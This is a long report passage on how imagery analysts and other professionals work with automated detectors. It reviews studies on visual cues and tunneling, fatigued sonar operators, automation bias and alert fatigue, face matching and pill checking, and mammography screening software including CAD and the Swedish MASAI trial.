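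An experimenter could distinguish early stopping from tunneling by letting people continue after their first report and tracking their eyes. The distinction matters because the two need different remedies. Requiring analysts to search each image again after a find would reduce early stopping, but if the boxes stay on the screen, the second search may follow them just as the first did. Hiding the boxes during part of the search would address tunneling more directly.

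Later experiments partly support tunneling. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people noticed more unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. They presumably looked around more because they had learned the cues could be wrong. In Warden's three experiments, people searched for a routine target, sometimes with a cue, and for a rarer, more important target that was never cued. The experiments used a wide desktop display, a headset and a moving virtual scene. Cues improved the search in all three, and people tended to follow wrong cues, but there was only a trend towards missing the important target. Cues may therefore do less harm at an analyst's desk than they did in the 1998 experiment.

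Yeh's result also means that a better detector could make analysts search the rest of an image less carefully. They can still miss fewer targets overall. Suppose a detector marks 78 of 100 targets and the analyst finds 60% of the other 22, missing about nine. If a better detector marks 95 and the analyst finds only 30% of the remaining five, the analyst misses three or four. But if neither detector recognises a new type of launcher, the analyst would find 60% of those launchers with the first detector and only 30% with the better one.

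### Sonar operators awake for a day

The US Navy has tested cues on people who search for threats as part of their job. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 trained personnel who searched sonar pictures of the seabed over more than 24 hours without sleep. The pictures came from practice missions, with artificial targets added. Each set contained five objects of the operator's main target type and five of two other types.

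The cueing system drew dashed circles around possible targets of the main type. Operators accepted or rejected each circle, and gave every object they reported a confidence rating from 1 to 5. They did three sessions with circles and one without, which was at either 7 am or 6 pm on the first day.

The system's own hit and false alarm rates are secret. Smith and colleagues disclose only that it marked a high proportion of the main targets and some false ones, and that it performed like systems already in service.

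| Session | Circles | Main targets found | Confidence in false alarms (1–5) | Trust in the system (1–7) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | No | 78.7% | 2.17 | – | 89 min |
| First day | Yes | 79.4% | 2.11 | 3.40 | 103 min |
| After midnight | Yes | 80.5% | 2.19 | 3.20 | 84 min |
| Next morning | Yes | 78.3% | 2.46 | 2.91 | 73 min |

The circles made almost no difference to detection when the operators were alert. Detection rates with and without the circles differed by 0.7 percentage points, or about one target in 180. The results were about 5.5 times more likely if the circles had no effect than if they had one, which is moderate evidence for no effect. Operators may have worked more slowly with the circles, though the evidence for this was weak.

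The operators' false alarm rate on the first day was 80% without circles and 82% with them. These figures are much higher than an ordinary false alarm rate would be because Smith and colleagues did not count the empty seabed that operators correctly ignored. The rate fell to about 73% in the two night-time and morning sessions.

The scoring may have hidden a small benefit of the circles, because an operator who reported a main target but rejected its circle scored a miss. Operators rejected about a fifth of the correct circles, which would account for most of their misses if the system marked nearly every target. In that case, the circles led operators to the right places, but the operators had trouble deciding what they saw there.

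Tired operators found as many targets as before, but there is no way to tell whether the circles were the reason, because every session after midnight included them. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, operators had also kept up their performance through a night without any cues. Smith and colleagues think experience is the more likely explanation. They had access to these specialists for only a short time and could not run a second night.

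By the second morning, operators had become more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6. The Navy uses these ratings to decide what to send to investigate an object, so tired operators could cause it to send people or equipment to investigate rocks. Trust in the system also fell, although operators kept accepting and rejecting circles at about the same rates. Smith and colleagues mainly attribute the loss of trust to fatigue. But by then the operators had also seen the system make mistakes over three sessions, which might have lowered their trust even if they had been well rested.

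The system was built to mark only one of the three target types, so the experiment could have tested whether its circles made operators overlook the two uncued types. However, the published hit rates cover only the marked type, so they don't show whether this happened.

### Where the eyes go

Eye tracking can show whether a cue draws a person's gaze to a target or helps them recognise a target they are already looking at. In Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), *Errors in visual search*, 20 students looked for a T among Ls on a mottled background. Each display had 24 letters and appeared twice, once plain and once with a yellow box around every letter. The boxes showed where the letters were but not which one was the T.

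The boxes reduced misses only for the faintest Ts, mainly by getting students to look at places they had skipped in the plain displays. When students still missed a faint T, they had usually looked at or near it without recognising it. They spent less time on each look when there were boxes, so the boxes may have made recognition slightly easier too.

A detector that boxed every letter, as this experiment did, would have perfect recall but very low precision. Half the displays contained a T, so only one box in 48, or about 2%, enclosed a target. The boxes still helped people find faint targets. Because every letter was boxed, however, the experiment could not test whether people neglect unmarked targets. Checking 48 boxes for each target would also be tedious in an imagery cell.

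In earlier online experiments, the same researchers had found that people often missed the same faint target both times they saw a display. Boxes mostly reduced these repeated misses, which suggests that boxes can help people find targets they would miss again on a second look. Dots flashed at random places did not help, and neither did a window that moved across the display in a spiral. The boxes slowed people down in the online version but had no clear effect on speed in the eye-tracking version.

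Like radiologists, analysts usually see boxes around only some objects. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single abnormal spot. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to imitate software that marks 80% of the spots, and the boxes were visible from the start. On X-rays with a correct box, the radiologists reached the spot 1.3 seconds sooner and looked at it 1.3 seconds longer. They also looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

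This wider coverage is the opposite of tunneling, but the radiologists also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each X-ray with boxes, and more time usually means more coverage. An analyst with a long queue may not have that extra time. All three radiologists did the session with boxes first, and may have read faster and less thoroughly in the session without boxes, two weeks or more later, because they had become used to the task. In a mammography study that Matsumoto and colleagues cite, readers with AI support looked longer at the suspicious areas and at less of the rest of the breast, though their accuracy improved.

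Results for the unmarked spots varied from one radiologist to another. Twelve X-rays had a spot but no box. One radiologist found eight of these spots without the software and two with it. The other two did slightly better with the software, one going from seven spots to eight and the other from five to seven. In another twelve X-rays, the spot had no box but something harmless did. On these, the first radiologist's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 16.7% with the software, while the others' did not change.

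On correctly marked X-rays, this radiologist was also by far the fastest of the three, typically taking about five seconds while the others took 13 to 15, and looked at about half the lung area. Someone who reads this quickly may have little time to look outside the boxes. But the main analysis of eye movements left out the unmarked spots, so it is unclear whether the radiologist failed to look at them or looked and assumed they were harmless because they had no box. Three people are too few to show how common this behaviour is.

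### Boxes, regions, lists and colours

Software can direct an analyst's attention in other ways than by drawing a plain box, and each leaves the analyst with different work.

| Design | What the analyst sees | What the analyst still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Box | The exact place of a possible target | Check it, then search everywhere else |
| Region | An area likely to contain a target | Search the area, then everywhere else |
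| Ranked list | Detections in order of priority | Find each one in the image and decide when to stop |
| Graded confidence | A score or shade for each box | Judge how much the score is worth |
| Uncertain edges | Colours showing which edges may be wrong | Correct the edges and look for missing objects |

Highlighting a region saves less time than boxing the target. In the example with 48 vehicles, highlighting an area with 12 of them would cut the average search from 13 seconds to four, compared with 1.5 seconds for a correct box. But the analyst would also look at the launcher's neighbours and might notice the command vehicle. The nuclear device experiment included a rough test of precision. Half the scouts saw the aiming mark on the target itself, and the rest saw it in a fixed place on the display, so they knew only that the target was somewhere in view. Yeh and colleagues found no clear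 difference in how fast the two groups found cued targets, but with eight people in each group they could easily have missed one.

The group with marks on the target was less accurate at telling friendly tanks and soldiers from enemy ones. They had to judge by the direction each was facing. A mark can cover the detail needed to identify an object, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the soldiers had no marks. Letting analysts switch boxes off before they identify an object would be a simple precaution.

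Software can also combine a general cue with an exact one. Warden found that this helped most in a headset with a narrow field of view, where people needed to know which way to turn before they could use an exact mark. An analyst who has zoomed in on one corner of a large satellite image has a similar problem, and a small overview map could show where the other boxes are. The combination also made people slightly more likely to follow wrong cues. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) compared an arrow, a small map and a picture of the target in a search among 48 objects in a room. Warden later cited it among several studies in which people followed mistaken cues more readily when the cues were more realistic.

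A ranked list is useful when an analyst can't review everything, since the most important detections come first. But if the software ranks them by confidence score, equipment that was rare in the detector's training data will probably be near the bottom. A list also makes the analyst look away from the image. In *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) studied the trade-off for soldiers between symbols drawn over the scene, which add clutter, and symbols on a separate handheld display, which force people to look back and forth.

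Showing a confidence score with each box could help an analyst decide which boxes need a closer look. Smith and colleagues suggest doing this for sonar operators, because a circle alone doesn't show how sure the system is, but they regard the benefit as an open question. The score also doesn't measure how accurately the box is placed, so a detector can be nearly certain that an object is a tank and still draw the box in slightly the wrong place.

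In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a display for that problem. They had 120 people correct a detector's boxes on pictures taken from a car. Some saw boxes whose edges ranged from blue, where the detector's uncertainty was low, to red, where it was high. The researchers measured how well each corrected box matched the true one by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered.

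The detector's boxes scored 86.9% before correction. People raised this to 88.3% without colours and 89.0% with them, so the improvement was about 50% larger with colours. People also took about two seconds less per picture with colours, though the evidence for this was weaker. Without colours, they had mostly adjusted boxes that were already good and left the doubtful ones alone. After the researchers adjusted for the initial quality of the detector's boxes, the gain in accuracy from colours was statistically significant only on the harder pictures.

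Imagery analysts could use coloured edges when they measure a missile from its box. The colours would not help them find a missile without a box, and might draw their attention further towards the existing boxes.

The Navy's dashed-circle experiment is the closest of these to a test on overhead imagery, because its operators looked down on the seabed as an analyst looks down on an airfield. The others used eye-level terrain, rooms, roads, letters or X-rays. An imagery unit could run its own test by giving analysts old images with two known targets, only one of them in a box, and letting them report as many objects as they liked. If analysts who saw the box found the other target less often than those who saw the plain image, the difference would show how much the boxes reduce detection of unmarked targets.

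## When do analysts trust a detector too much or too little?

Once a box has led an analyst to an object, the analyst has to decide whether to believe the label. Military operators have trusted automated identifications both too little and too much. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's tracking and identification software contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) partly blames the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

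Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for following a machine despite other available evidence, whether it flags something or flags nothing. "Algorithm aversion" means rejecting a program's advice despite evidence that the program is more reliable than one's own judgment. A single wrong decision doesn't prove either. An analyst who accepts labels from a detector that is right 95% of the time will sometimes accept a wrong one, and accepting it may still have been reasonable.

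### Compliance and reliance

Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is relaxing when it is silent. An analyst complies by opening an image the detector has flagged, and relies on the detector by skipping images it hasn't flagged. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this with pilots who flew a simulated drone while looking for targets on the ground and watching gauges for system failures. A sound warned them of failures, but not always correctly. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes a partial repeat of the experiment that tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots. One group had no alerts and another had perfect ones. The other two groups had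 alerts that were 60% reliable, with three false alarms and one miss for one group, and three misses and one false alarm for the other. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mainly false alarms | Mainly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
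| System failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Ground targets found, when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Pilots whose system tended to miss failures still responded quickly to its alerts, looking at the gauges within four seconds. But they no longer trusted that no alert meant no failure, so they kept checking the gauges and spent less time looking at the picture of the ground. They also seemed to find fewer targets, although the difference was not statistically significant. Pilots whose system tended to give false alarms took about 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, then spent several more seconds checking that the failure was real.

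When pilots were busy, both unreliable systems were worse than no alerts. The groups were small and each pilot faced only ten failures, so the percentages are imprecise. The alerts also concerned the drone's gauges, which are easier to check than a blurred shape under a tree.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Over 80 trials, one unreliable aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. The other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse at telling failures from normal readings (d' of 2.04) than those with the miss-prone aid (2.61) or no aid (3.03).

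The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could have safely ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. But even when the alarm was silent, their joystick control was worse than that of students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. The simple theory is therefore right that misses mainly damage reliance, but false alarms damaged reliance as well as compliance.

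Detecting military targets is closer to an imagery analyst's work than watching gauges is. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, studied an aid that searched for targets alongside the operator of a simulated drone. Dixon and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which false alarms disrupted the operator's other task at least as much as misses did.

Wickens and colleagues estimate that an aid stops being useful when its reliability falls to about 70%. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, warns that this figure combines results from very different studies and needs more testing before anyone applies it to target searches. The figure would also be easy to misuse with imagery, because a detector that marks nothing is nearly always right when targets are rare.

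### The cry-wolf effect and alert fatigue

Dixon and colleagues use "cry wolf" for the extreme loss of compliance, when people disregard alerts entirely. The students in their study still accepted 93% of the true alarms, along with 35% of the false ones. But 56% of the aid's alarms were true, a far higher share than an imagery analyst can expect when targets are rare.

A detector that performs like the searcher described earlier reports 90% of targets and 10% of empty places. If 1% of 10,000 places contain a target, it produces 1,080 alerts, of which 90 are real. If the analyst reviewing them can separate targets from other objects with a d' of 2.56 and wants to make as few errors as possible, the formula gives a best criterion of about 0.94. The analyst then confirms about 57 of the real targets and 13 of the false alerts.

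The analyst has rejected a third of the targets the detector found, without being tired, careless or biased against software. When most alerts are false, rejecting most of them is a good way to avoid errors. An agency that cares more about missed launchers than wasted checks would have to tell its analysts to accept weaker evidence. In practice, analysts could reject an even larger share of real targets, because a detector's false alarms tend to look like targets and are therefore harder to dismiss correctly than ordinary scenery.

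People use "alert fatigue" more loosely, to mean that analysts pay less attention to each alert during a long stream of them. Reviewing 1,080 alerts at ten seconds each would take three hours, and an analyst who fully believed in the detector could still rush the last few hundred. Alert fatigue and cry-wolf behaviour often occur together, but they need different remedies, because a break may help a tired analyst without giving a sceptical one any reason to believe the next alert.

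Fatigue doesn't necessarily make people rely more on a machine. Wohleber's *Vigilance and Automation* (2019) found that people in a simulation of surveillance with several drones depended on the automation less as time went on. The Navy's sonar operators reported less trust by their second morning but kept accepting and rejecting circles at about the same rates, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for recording what people do.

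### Camouflaged soldiers

An analyst can also lose trust in a detector after it makes a few errors that look stupid. In Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), *The role of trust in automation reliance*, students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain and reported whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

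People notice only some of a machine's errors, often those on pictures they found easy. If a soldier is standing in plain view and the detection aid reports nobody, a student may well conclude that the aid is hopeless on hard pictures. That conclusion is unsafe because different things are difficult for software and for people. Esri's detector once marked a boat near San Diego as an aircraft. Few analysts would make that error, but it is weak evidence about how well the detector finds aircraft in shadow.

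Dzindolet and colleagues also told some students why the aid might make mistakes. The explanation restored their trust and made them rely on the aid more, even when they should not have. An agency that explains a detector's odd errors to its analysts might therefore reduce unfair distrust but also lead them to trust the detector too much. To avoid this, the briefing would have to help analysts recognise which detections are likely to be wrong.

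### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn measured how people respond to advice about identifying aircraft. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented adults in cities.

Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds and then ten timed ones. The last five were harder because part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they answered, received advice and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The experimenters randomly varied whether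 the advice was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The result for the most experienced people is less certain than the sample of 9,000 suggests. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so high scores came mostly from people's own reports of their familiarity and experience.

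Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| – from a well-tested source | 11.7% | 8.5% |
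| – from a source still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| – from an AI algorithm | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| – from a human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Changed to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong (easier rounds) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Changed to a right answer when the AI was right (easier rounds) | about 10% | about 11% |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the source was well tested, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. Neither group responded very differently to a human and an AI. (The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates of change, 23% for the public and 14% for cadets, and do not explain the difference.)

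Kahn and colleagues adjusted the 18.2% and 8.3% estimates for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. They don't publish the rates in the last row, which are rough calculations from their counts, assuming half the advice was right. By these calculations, cadets changed to a right answer slightly more often than to a wrong one, while the public did the opposite. The cadets' pattern is a sign of good judgment, because when people's first answers are mostly right, most advice that contradicts them is wrong. But the pattern is based on only about 50 changed answers.

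Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice. This figure is probably much too high, because their totals match the number of all such rounds, including those in which the person's first answer already agreed with the AI's. Someone who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it seems to have been counted as averse to algorithms.

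The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. The public's practice score was barely better than chance, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little basis for rejecting bad advice. The difference in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but neither those scores nor background in AI predicted who followed wrong advice, so it is hard to attribute the difference to West Point's AI training. The cadets had also volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and they took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had made AI much more familiar.

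The experiment tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and could not measure errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Errors of omission may be the larger danger for an analyst who opens only the images a detector has marked.

### Does expertise protect analysts?

Experienced analysts might reasonably expect to resist bad advice better than students do, because they know what a missile launcher looks like and can check a label against the picture. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to interpret data. They note that experts can often decide from the raw data without an explanation of the AI's recommendation. This gives some support to the idea that automation bias should be weaker when experts do familiar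 work.

Ziadeh and Knoche's survey can't settle whether expertise protects people from following bad advice, because the studies it covers differed in their tasks, software and users all at once. If doctors resisted bad advice in one study and students followed it in another, expertise might explain the difference, but so might an easier task or a clumsier program. Ziadeh and Knoche found that studies disagreed even about whether experts show automation bias, and they criticise the field for testing too few of the software's intended users. A better test would give experts and novices the same pictures with the same wrong advice, and then also give the experts some unfamiliar material. Radiologists have followed wrong advice in experiments even though they know their material.

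Experience with a particular detector may even make analysts more likely to trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Years of seeing a detector correctly label parked airliners could make an analyst less likely to question it when it labels a decoy as an airliner.

A job title also does not guarantee skill at the task. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, cite evidence that passport officers, even very experienced ones, are not necessarily better than the general public at matching a face to a photograph. Imagery analysts get more specialised training, but an expert in ships may be close to a novice with air-defence radars.

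### Stating accuracy and showing scores

Kokje and colleagues used face matching to test two obvious remedies. Volunteers decided whether two photographs showed the same person, while an AI program displayed "match" or "mismatch". Both faces are in plain view, so the task is more like checking a label than searching a scene.

In the first experiment, 94 students were told that the program was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. The same program made all the predictions and was about 93% accurate. Its advice clearly improved performance when students believed it was 95% accurate or did not know its accuracy. The benefit was smaller and statistically uncertain when they believed it was 70% accurate. But the three conditions did not differ reliably, so there was no sign that stating the accuracy helped. A single accuracy figure can't help much because it doesn't show which predictions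 are wrong.

In another experiment, 75 people compared pairs of faces and saw a program's similarity rating for half of them. The ratings improved accuracy by only 1.13 percentage points, and they didn't help when the program was wrong. People were about 29 points less accurate on those pairs than on pairs the program got right.

Most of the program's errors had ratings close to the cutoff between "match" and "mismatch", but people did not make good use of this. Kokje and colleagues suggest passing such borderline cases to a person, so that users don't have to interpret the rating. An imagery cell could do the same with detections that barely reach its confidence threshold, though this would not catch a decoy with a score of 0.99.

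On average, people with the program's help did no better than the program alone. They accepted some of its wrong answers and rejected some of its right ones. But individual accuracy varied widely, and 30 of the 94 students in the first experiment were more accurate than the program even without its help. Finding out which analysts are better than the detector at a given task may be more useful than telling all of them how accurate it is.

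### Deciding before seeing the advice

An analyst who sees the machine's label first may look only for evidence that it is right. Psychologists call this pull towards the first answer anchoring. Showing the machine's answer later should reduce it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing so.

In one experiment, 80 people could choose when to see the program's answer. They asked for it on 26.5% of the pairs, presumably when they were unsure, and then followed the advice more than when the program always displayed it. They avoided some bad advice by not asking but also missed some good advice, so their overall accuracy did not change.

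In the other, 86 people gave their own answer first and saw the program's answer only if it disagreed. Their final accuracy was 93.17%, slightly above the program's 92.5%. From the rates that Kokje and colleagues report, we can work out what happened in a typical 1,000 pairs.

| First answer and program's answer | Pairs | What people did | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 827 | Saw no advice | 827 |
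| Person wrong, program right | 98 | Changed 58, kept 40 | 58 |
| Person right, program wrong | 56 | Kept 47, changed 9 | 47 |
| Both wrong | 19 | Saw no advice | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 932 |

People's first answers were right 883 times, so the advice helped them considerably. They would have been right 981 times if they had settled every disagreement correctly. They were good at rejecting wrong advice but kept 40 wrong answers that the program had correctly challenged. They were also no more confident when they correctly accepted advice than when they made a mistake.

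Delaying the advice therefore made people less likely to accept it when it was wrong, but left them somewhat reluctant to accept it when it was right. The delay could not help with the 19 pairs on which the person and the program made the same mistake, because nothing prompted the person to look again. Overall, people did about as well as when they could see the advice from the start.

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether professionals do better with AI advice before or after making their own judgment. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which doctors diagnosed cases more accurately when the advice came after. In another, veterinary radiologists did better with the advice first, because they rarely revised an answer once they had given it.

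Kim and colleagues studied 50 licensed pharmacists who checked photographs of pills against prescriptions and rated their trust in an AI after each check. The experimenters chose pictures on which the AI was right only about 79% of the time. When the AI wrongly challenged pharmacists after they had correctly accepted a pill, their trust fell by about two points more, on a scale of 100, than when the same kind of error was visible from the start. The difference is small for a single error, but an imagery analyst might face dozens of wrong challenges in a shift.

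Delayed advice is also hard to combine with machine-first search. An analyst who sees only the images a detector has marked already knows that it found something, so they can't independently judge whether anything is there. They can still identify the object independently if the software hides the label and score at first. For example, the screen could show a box around a tank, and the analyst would have to enter "T-72" or "T-90" before seeing the detector's label.

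## What do breast screening and baggage screening show about people working with detectors?

Radiologists who read breast X-rays (mammograms) have worked with detectors since 1998, and many airport screeners have software that flags possible threats in bags. Like imagery analysts, both groups look for rare targets among many harmless shapes. Radiologists in national screening programmes read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

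Both professions can also check their work in ways that have no published equivalent in imagery cells. Cancer registries show which women turned out to have cancer after a radiologist had cleared them, and airports add artificial threats to X-ray images and count how many their screeners find.

Radiologists use "sensitivity" to mean the share of cancers found, which is a hit rate and not d', and "recall" to mean calling a woman back for more tests.

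### The first detectors for mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) was software that marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to judge. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes an early test with 19 radiologists and 120 cases, 31 of them from women whose cancer was discovered only after a screening that found nothing. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without CAD and 42.1% with it. But they also wanted to call back more of the healthy women, 16.9% without CAD and 23.9% with it.

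American regulators approved CAD in 1998, and in 2002 Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, began paying more for mammograms read with it. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms. The results in everyday practice were disappointing. At seven American centres that adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002, biopsies rose by a fifth, while the number of cancers found stayed at about 4.2 per 1,000 mammograms.

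In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied 625,625 mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, using CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms. They found no benefit from CAD on any measure. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience with CAD does not explain the result. The table adds rough values of d', calculated from the published rates.

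| Readings | Cancers found, without → with CAD | Healthy women called back | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early test, 19 radiologists | 32.2% → 42.1% | 16.9% → 23.9% | 0.50 → 0.51 |
| Seven centres, before and after adoption | 80.4% → 84.0% | 9.8% → 12.8% | 2.15 → 2.13 |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | 87.3% → 85.3% | 8.6% → 8.4% | 2.51 → 2.43 |
| Lehman and colleagues, the 107 who worked both ways | 89.6% → 83.3% | 10.4% → 9.3% | 2.52 → 2.29 |

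In the first two rows, d' hardly changed. CAD made radiologists more willing to report cancer but no better at recognising it. They could have achieved the same result without it by lowering their own criterion for reporting. There were signs of this in the early test, but they were easy to overlook beside a ten-point rise in cancers found.

The last row suggests that CAD did harm, but it is weaker evidence. Lehman and colleagues did not randomly assign mammograms to CAD, and these 107 radiologists read only 12% of their mammograms without it. The statistical uncertainty is also large, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

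One likely reason for the failure is that the software made so many false marks that radiologists learned to dismiss its marks, including the occasional correct one. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even if CAD helped radiologists find 20% more cancers, the most optimistic estimate, they would find only about one more per 1,000 women. For each extra cancer found, they would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. In the early test, the software had marked 82% of the cases without cancer.

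Radiologists also seem to have taken the absence of a CAD mark as a sign that there was no cancer. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible cancers when CAD had not marked them. A radiologist who ignores most marks but looks less carefully where there are none gains little from the cancers CAD detects and is more likely to overlook the ones it misses.

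CAD looked better in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reviews a study of 28,204 women in which one reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06. The reader with CAD called back 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for two readers. These results do not contradict the American ones, because the British study tested whether CAD could replace a second reader, while the American studies tested whether it improved a single reader's results.

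The two methods found nearly equal numbers of cancers, but only 170 of the 227 cancers detected were found by both. Two readers found about 29 that the reader with CAD missed, and the reader with CAD found about 28 that the two readers missed. An imagery cell that replaced its second analyst with a detector could likewise find the same number of launchers but start missing a different kind.

In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, British researchers had readers practise on sets of mammograms in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, to get them used to dismissing false marks when cancer is rare. Analysts could practise in the same way before using a new detector, though someone would need to check that they had not learned to dismiss correct marks too.

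### The Swedish trial

The best evidence for newer software comes from the Swedish trial MASAI, which randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without software. In the other, a program trained on more than 200,000 examinations determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* how the program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. If it was 8 or higher, they read the images first without marks, then with the program's marks on suspicious spots. The program also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists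 were told to call these women back unless the alarm was obviously false.

The scores separated the women very well. The next table covers about 40,000 women from the group with software, whom Lång and colleagues analysed first to check that the trial was safe.

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One, no marks | 6 | About 5,000 |
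| 8–9 | 6,351 | One, with marks | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two, with marks | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues designed the trial to use the bias that a machine's advice creates, essentially trying to benefit from the low-prevalence effect. They expected radiologists to demand more evidence on examinations with low scores, which would reduce false alarms, and less on those with high scores, which would reduce misses.

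This is sensible but risky. The formula for the fewest total errors puts the criterion for a searcher with a d' of 2.56 at about 1.0 if one examination in 14 contains a cancer, and at about 3.3 if one in 5,000 does. At 3.3, the searcher would miss 98% of the cancers in the low-risk pile. Radiologists would not set the criterion that high, because they regard a missed cancer as much worse than a false alarm, but the trial still had to check whether the single reader was missing cancers.

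The trial followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening and before the next one. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the screening results for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) adds the follow-up.

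| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This is an improvement in telling cancers from healthy tissue, rather than a change of criterion like the one CAD had produced.

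The result for interval cancers is less certain. The software group had 12% fewer, but the true difference could be from 35% fewer to 18% more. This result met the trial's goal of showing that the software would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the trial divided the women at random, the other group probably had a similar number of tumours, about 65 of which had not been found after two years. Some may have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. If they were already present at the first screening, two radiologists without software had found fewer than 73.8% of the cancers. It is hard to know how many targets a search has missed, even with a national registry and two years of follow-up.

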